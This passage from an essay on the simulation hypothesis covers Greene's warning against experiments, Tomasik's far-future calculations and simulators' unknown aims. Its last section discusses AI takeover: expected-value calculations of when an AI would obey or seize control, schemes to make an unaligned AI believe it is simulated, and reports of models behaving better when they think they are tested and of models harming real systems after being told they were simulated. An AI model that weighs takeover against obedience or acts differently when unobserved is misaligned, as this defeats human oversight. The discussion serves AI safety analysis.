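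Greene illustrates the danger with Margaret, a computer scientist who is writing a program to run millions of simulations of her past. To save computing power, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs it. In the others, she lives out her natural life. Running the program is worth 1 to Margaret if she is at the base level and −1 if she is simulated, because it would kill her. Not running it is worth 0.

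Suppose that the program runs exactly a million simulations, and that every Margaret has the same reasons and makes the same choice. If she runs it, only one of 1,000,001 Margarets is at the base level, so the expected utility of running it is

1/1,000,001 − 1,000,000/1,000,001 ≈ −1.

She should not run the program. But once she is sure she won't, she can infer that the Margaret at the base level didn't run it either. In that case nobody has simulated her, and running the program would be safe.

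Under evidential decision theory, which takes account of what a choice is evidence for, she should still refrain. Causal decision theory is based only on what a choice would bring about, and some of its defenders say it yields no stable recommendation for her, because each decision undermines the belief that supported it. Greene thinks running the program is plainly irrational.

We are less sure than Margaret that simulators would stop us, but Greene argues that this makes little difference. Physicists would not accept even a 0.001% chance of destroying the world unless an experiment promised extreme rewards. (As Thomas argues, running simulations ourselves need not raise the odds that we are simulated, but anyone who already thinks it fairly likely faces Greene's risk.)

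Greene extends the warning to experiments such as searching for a grid in the paths of cosmic rays, and compares them to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If an experiment finds nothing, it gives only weak evidence that we are not simulated. If it proves that we are simulated, history will take a course that would be impossible at the base level, which could make the simulation useless for research. Philosophical argument is safer, because people at the base level would argue about simulations too.

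Suppose we give odds of one in three that we are simulated, one in 1,000 that the experiment would then find proof, and one in ten that the simulators would respond by ending our world. The experiment then has about a 0.003% chance of killing everyone, or some 270,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. These figures are invented, but they show that Greene's argument, unlike the mugger's, needs no victims beyond the people we already know about.

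### What simulations do to the value of the far future

Some people who want to do as much good as possible try to shape the far future, because many more people may live then than now. Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that this reasoning leaves out simulated people who think they are living now. Most simulations are probably short, because simulators can run many short ones with the computing power needed for one long one. In a short simulation, helping people and animals alive today still does good, but work for the far future is wasted.

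The reasoning can be put in a simplified form. Let E be the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, measured in years of human life, and N the amount in the whole future of an unsimulated civilization. If its descendants devote a fraction F of N to simulating periods like ours, they create FN/E simulated Earths. The people on these Earths reason as their counterparts on the original do, so a decision to help those alive today takes effect on all of them. Its value is proportional to

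E × (1 + FN/E) = E + FN.

A decision to work for the far future matters only on the original Earth, where its value is proportional to N × T × D. Here T is how much more a year of future experience matters than a year of ours, and D is a discount because the far future is harder to influence. The value of working for the far future, divided by the value of helping now, is therefore

T × D / (E/N + F).

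Tomasik sets T at 10⁴, which would be right if one part in 10,000 of future experience were 100 million times as intense as ours. D is 10⁻³, the product of one tenth for the difficulty of telling whether an effort will help or harm and one hundredth for the chance that later generations will undo it. F is 10⁻⁶ because he guesses that one part in 10,000 of future experience will occur in ancestor simulations and that one in a hundred of these will cover a period like ours. E/N might be 10⁻³⁰.

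| Share of the future spent simulating periods like ours (F) | Simulated Earths for each original | Value of far-future work relative to helping now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10³¹ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻² | 10²⁸ | 1,000 |

By Tomasik's own figures, working for the far future is still ten million times as valuable as helping now. That is far from Hanson's advice to live for today, but also far below the factor of 10³¹ that applies if nobody runs simulations. With these values of T and D, the ratio cannot fall below about 10, because F cannot exceed 1. If future experience matters no more than ours, so that T is 1, helping now is better once F exceeds one in a thousand.

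The ratio already allows for the possible reply that people should act as if they were on the original Earth, since their actions matter most there. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's remark that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because if you are right your actions matter a lot. With F at 10⁻⁶, the chance of being on the original Earth is about 10⁻²⁴, but far-future work there is worth 10³¹ times as much as helping now, and multiplying the two gives 10⁷.

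The argument also does not require much confidence that there will be simulations. If there is a 1% chance that F is 10⁻⁶ and a 99% chance that it is zero, the expected number of simulated Earths is 10²² and the ratio rises only to 10⁹. This calculation treats a person as deciding for all their copies at once. Someone who thinks of themselves as one of the copies gets the same answer from Thomas's inequality, provided the 1% is their credence assuming they are unsimulated. If it is their overall credence, they are at least 99% sure of being on the original Earth, and the ratio goes back to about 10³¹.

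Making the future larger hardly changes the result, because a civilization with more computing power can also run more simulations. Replacing 10³⁰ with 3↑↑↑↑3 leaves the ratio at 10⁷ as long as F stays at 10⁻⁶. The argument avoids becoming another Pascal's Mugging because the number of simulated Earths grows with the stakes, whereas Yudkowsky's 10²⁰ simulated Earths reduced a person's influence by a fixed factor. Tomasik admits that F might shrink if simulators had enormous computing power, since they could soon run every history that interested them. But some might value ancestor simulations for their own sake, and he guesses that F would probably not fall below 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰.

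### When one guess cancels another

Tomasik's ratio depends on how many simulations there are and how long they last, but hardly on what simulators like. Once their reactions matter, good advice can become bad. For example, Tomasik would like to reduce wild animal suffering, perhaps by reducing habitats. But a world with fewer animals might take less computing power to simulate, and the simulators could use what is left over to run more worlds with animals in them.

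Monitoring wildlife raises the same difficulty. Tomasik supposes a 50% chance that simulators already model wild animals in detail, in which case monitoring would help people reduce the animals' suffering by 10%. He also supposes a 5% chance that monitoring would force simulators to model in detail animals they would otherwise have only sketched, which would create 90% of the normal amount of suffering where there had been almost none. The expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the normal amount, and the expected increase is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. If the 5% were 6%, a difference nobody has the evidence to detect, the expected increase would be 0.054 and monitoring would do more harm than good.

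This resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. Denis Diderot objected that there might be more than one god, and William James argued that God might not reward people who believe because of a calculation. Greene finds that people often compare the warning about experiments to the Wager, and answers that these objections work because Pascal promised an infinite reward. With finite stakes, people can compare probabilities as in any other decision.

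Greene is right about this, but the warning then needs evidence that one reaction is more likely than its opposite. Greene allows for simulators who want to study what happens when people discover they are simulated. Such simulators might keep a world that found proof and end one that did not. In the earlier example, finding proof had a 10% chance of ending our world. If it also had a 10% chance of saving a world the simulators would otherwise end, the expected gains and losses would cancel. If the chance of saving it were 9%, the experiment would still carry an expected net loss of about 27,000 lives.

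Even when the evidence favours neither of two hypotheses, one's credences in them might differ slightly. With eight billion lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ amounts to less than a hundred-thousandth of an expected life, which is small enough to ignore. The mugger's number was so large that any such difference would matter. The same problem arises without a mugger if one allows for simulators who will kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless we are entertaining.

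The best evidence about simulators is probably that anyone with a finite computer has to limit how much computing they do, whatever else they want. So the guesses that most simulations are short, and that simulators would stop one that kept needing more computing power, are more plausible than their opposites. Analogies with today's simulations are weaker evidence, because they suggest motives that favour different conduct from simulated people. A researcher wants them to behave as real people would, while an audience wants a good story.

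If we are simulated, our history also provides some evidence about what the simulators will tolerate. They have let our world continue through wars, many dull lives and more than twenty years of published argument about simulations. This counts against simulators who end a world as soon as its people suspect they are simulated, but less than it might seem to, because only people in a world that has not ended can make this observation.

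No comparable evidence shows whether simulators prefer kind people or entertaining ones. But people have ordinary reasons to be kind, and if the guesses about simulators cancel out, only those reasons remain. This supports Bostrom's advice over most of Hanson's.

### Agents that know who made them

AI systems have much better evidence about their makers than humans have about any simulators. Developers can run many copies of a system, place it in simulated surroundings and alter it, and they often publish what they want it to do.

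In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how the possibility of being simulated might restrain a powerful AI, which he calls "anthropic capture". According to Habdank's summary in *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals may behave in ways it expects simulators to reward if it thinks there is a substantial probability that it is simulated.

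A simple calculation shows why the AI's goals have to be modest. Suppose that obeying people in the real world gives the AI 99% of what it could get by seizing control. In a simulation, it gets everything it wants if it obeys and nothing if it doesn't. If it assigns probability p to being simulated, obeying is worth p + 0.99(1 − p) and seizing control is worth 1 − p, so obeying is better when p is above about 1%. Now suppose the AI wants as much of the universe as possible, and that seizing control of the real one is worth a billion times any reward from a simulator. If obeying in the real world gains it nothing, it will obey only if it thinks the chance that it is not simulated is at most about one in a billion.

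People might try to make such an AI think it is simulated. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, an online post, defends this idea and traces it to a message by Rolf Nelson in 2007. In one version, civilizations that keep control of their AI later simulate AIs that have seized control, and reward those that spare their makers. If half of all civilizations keep control and each of these runs two such simulations, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that can't tell them apart should then have a credence of 2/3 that it is simulated. Suppose that sparing humanity costs a real AI one planet and earns a simulated one ten planets in the outside world. The AI's expected gain from sparing humanity is

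2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 1 ≈ 6.3 planets.

Nate Soares argued earlier that this kind of reasoning would not save us. One objection is that the simulators would have to choose from an enormous number of possible AIs and could rarely pick the one that had really seized control. Defenders of the plan reply that the AI is equally ignorant about which AIs are likely to arise in the real world, so it can't infer from its own peculiarities that it is real. This dispute is much like the one over what a person's evidence can show about whether they are simulated.

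*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises the many-gods problem for AI. Even an AI that suspects there are simulators beyond our universe has no particular reason to think they care how it treats us. People could try to give it a reason by announcing in advance what they would reward. But the survivors would then have to keep a burdensome promise after the danger had passed, and the AI would have to think this more likely than other simulators rewarding the opposite.

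Habdank would instead train an AI on an account of what the simulator wants. In this worldview, called Simulation Theology, the simulator uses human lives to train minds for work in the outside world, much as engineers train robots in simulations. The AI plays no part in this training and will cease to exist when the simulation ends. It therefore has a purpose to serve, which is human flourishing, a stake in humanity's survival, and an observer from whom it can hide nothing. A harmful plan with an expected gain of G is irrational if

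p × q × L > G,

where p is the AI's credence in the worldview, q the probability that the plan would lead the simulator to intervene or end the simulation, and L the value that the AI places on the simulation's continuing. If p is 0.01, q is 0.1 and L is 10,000, the AI should reject any harmful plan that gains it less than 10.

Habdank says openly that the simulator's purpose was chosen to make an AI safer, not inferred from evidence. This leaves the worldview open to the many-gods objection, and an AI might even have evidence for a rival worldview. Habdank observes that in the simulations engineers use, the agents being trained define the simulation's purpose. An AI trained in simulated surroundings could reasonably suspect that any larger simulation also exists to train AIs.

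The worldview also includes a rule that would protect an AI from the mugger. Since nobody inside the simulation can know exactly what the simulator wants, nobody may claim to act with its approval. A supposed message from the simulator may change the AI's credence in the worldview, but must never lead the AI to do something it would not otherwise do. The inequality alone would not protect the AI, because if it accepted 3↑↑↑↑3 lives as the value of L, almost any credence in the mugger's story would make it pay.

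Habdank reports no test of whether Simulation Theology changes an AI's behaviour. The paper proposes comparing nine versions of the same model. One would learn the whole worldview, while others would learn only about the observer, only about a threat of shutdown, or an equally elaborate story unrelated to safety. Habdank cites earlier experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real.

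Anthropic described the opposite error in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. Testers had told models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models then took harmful actions against real computer systems while pursuing their assigned tasks.
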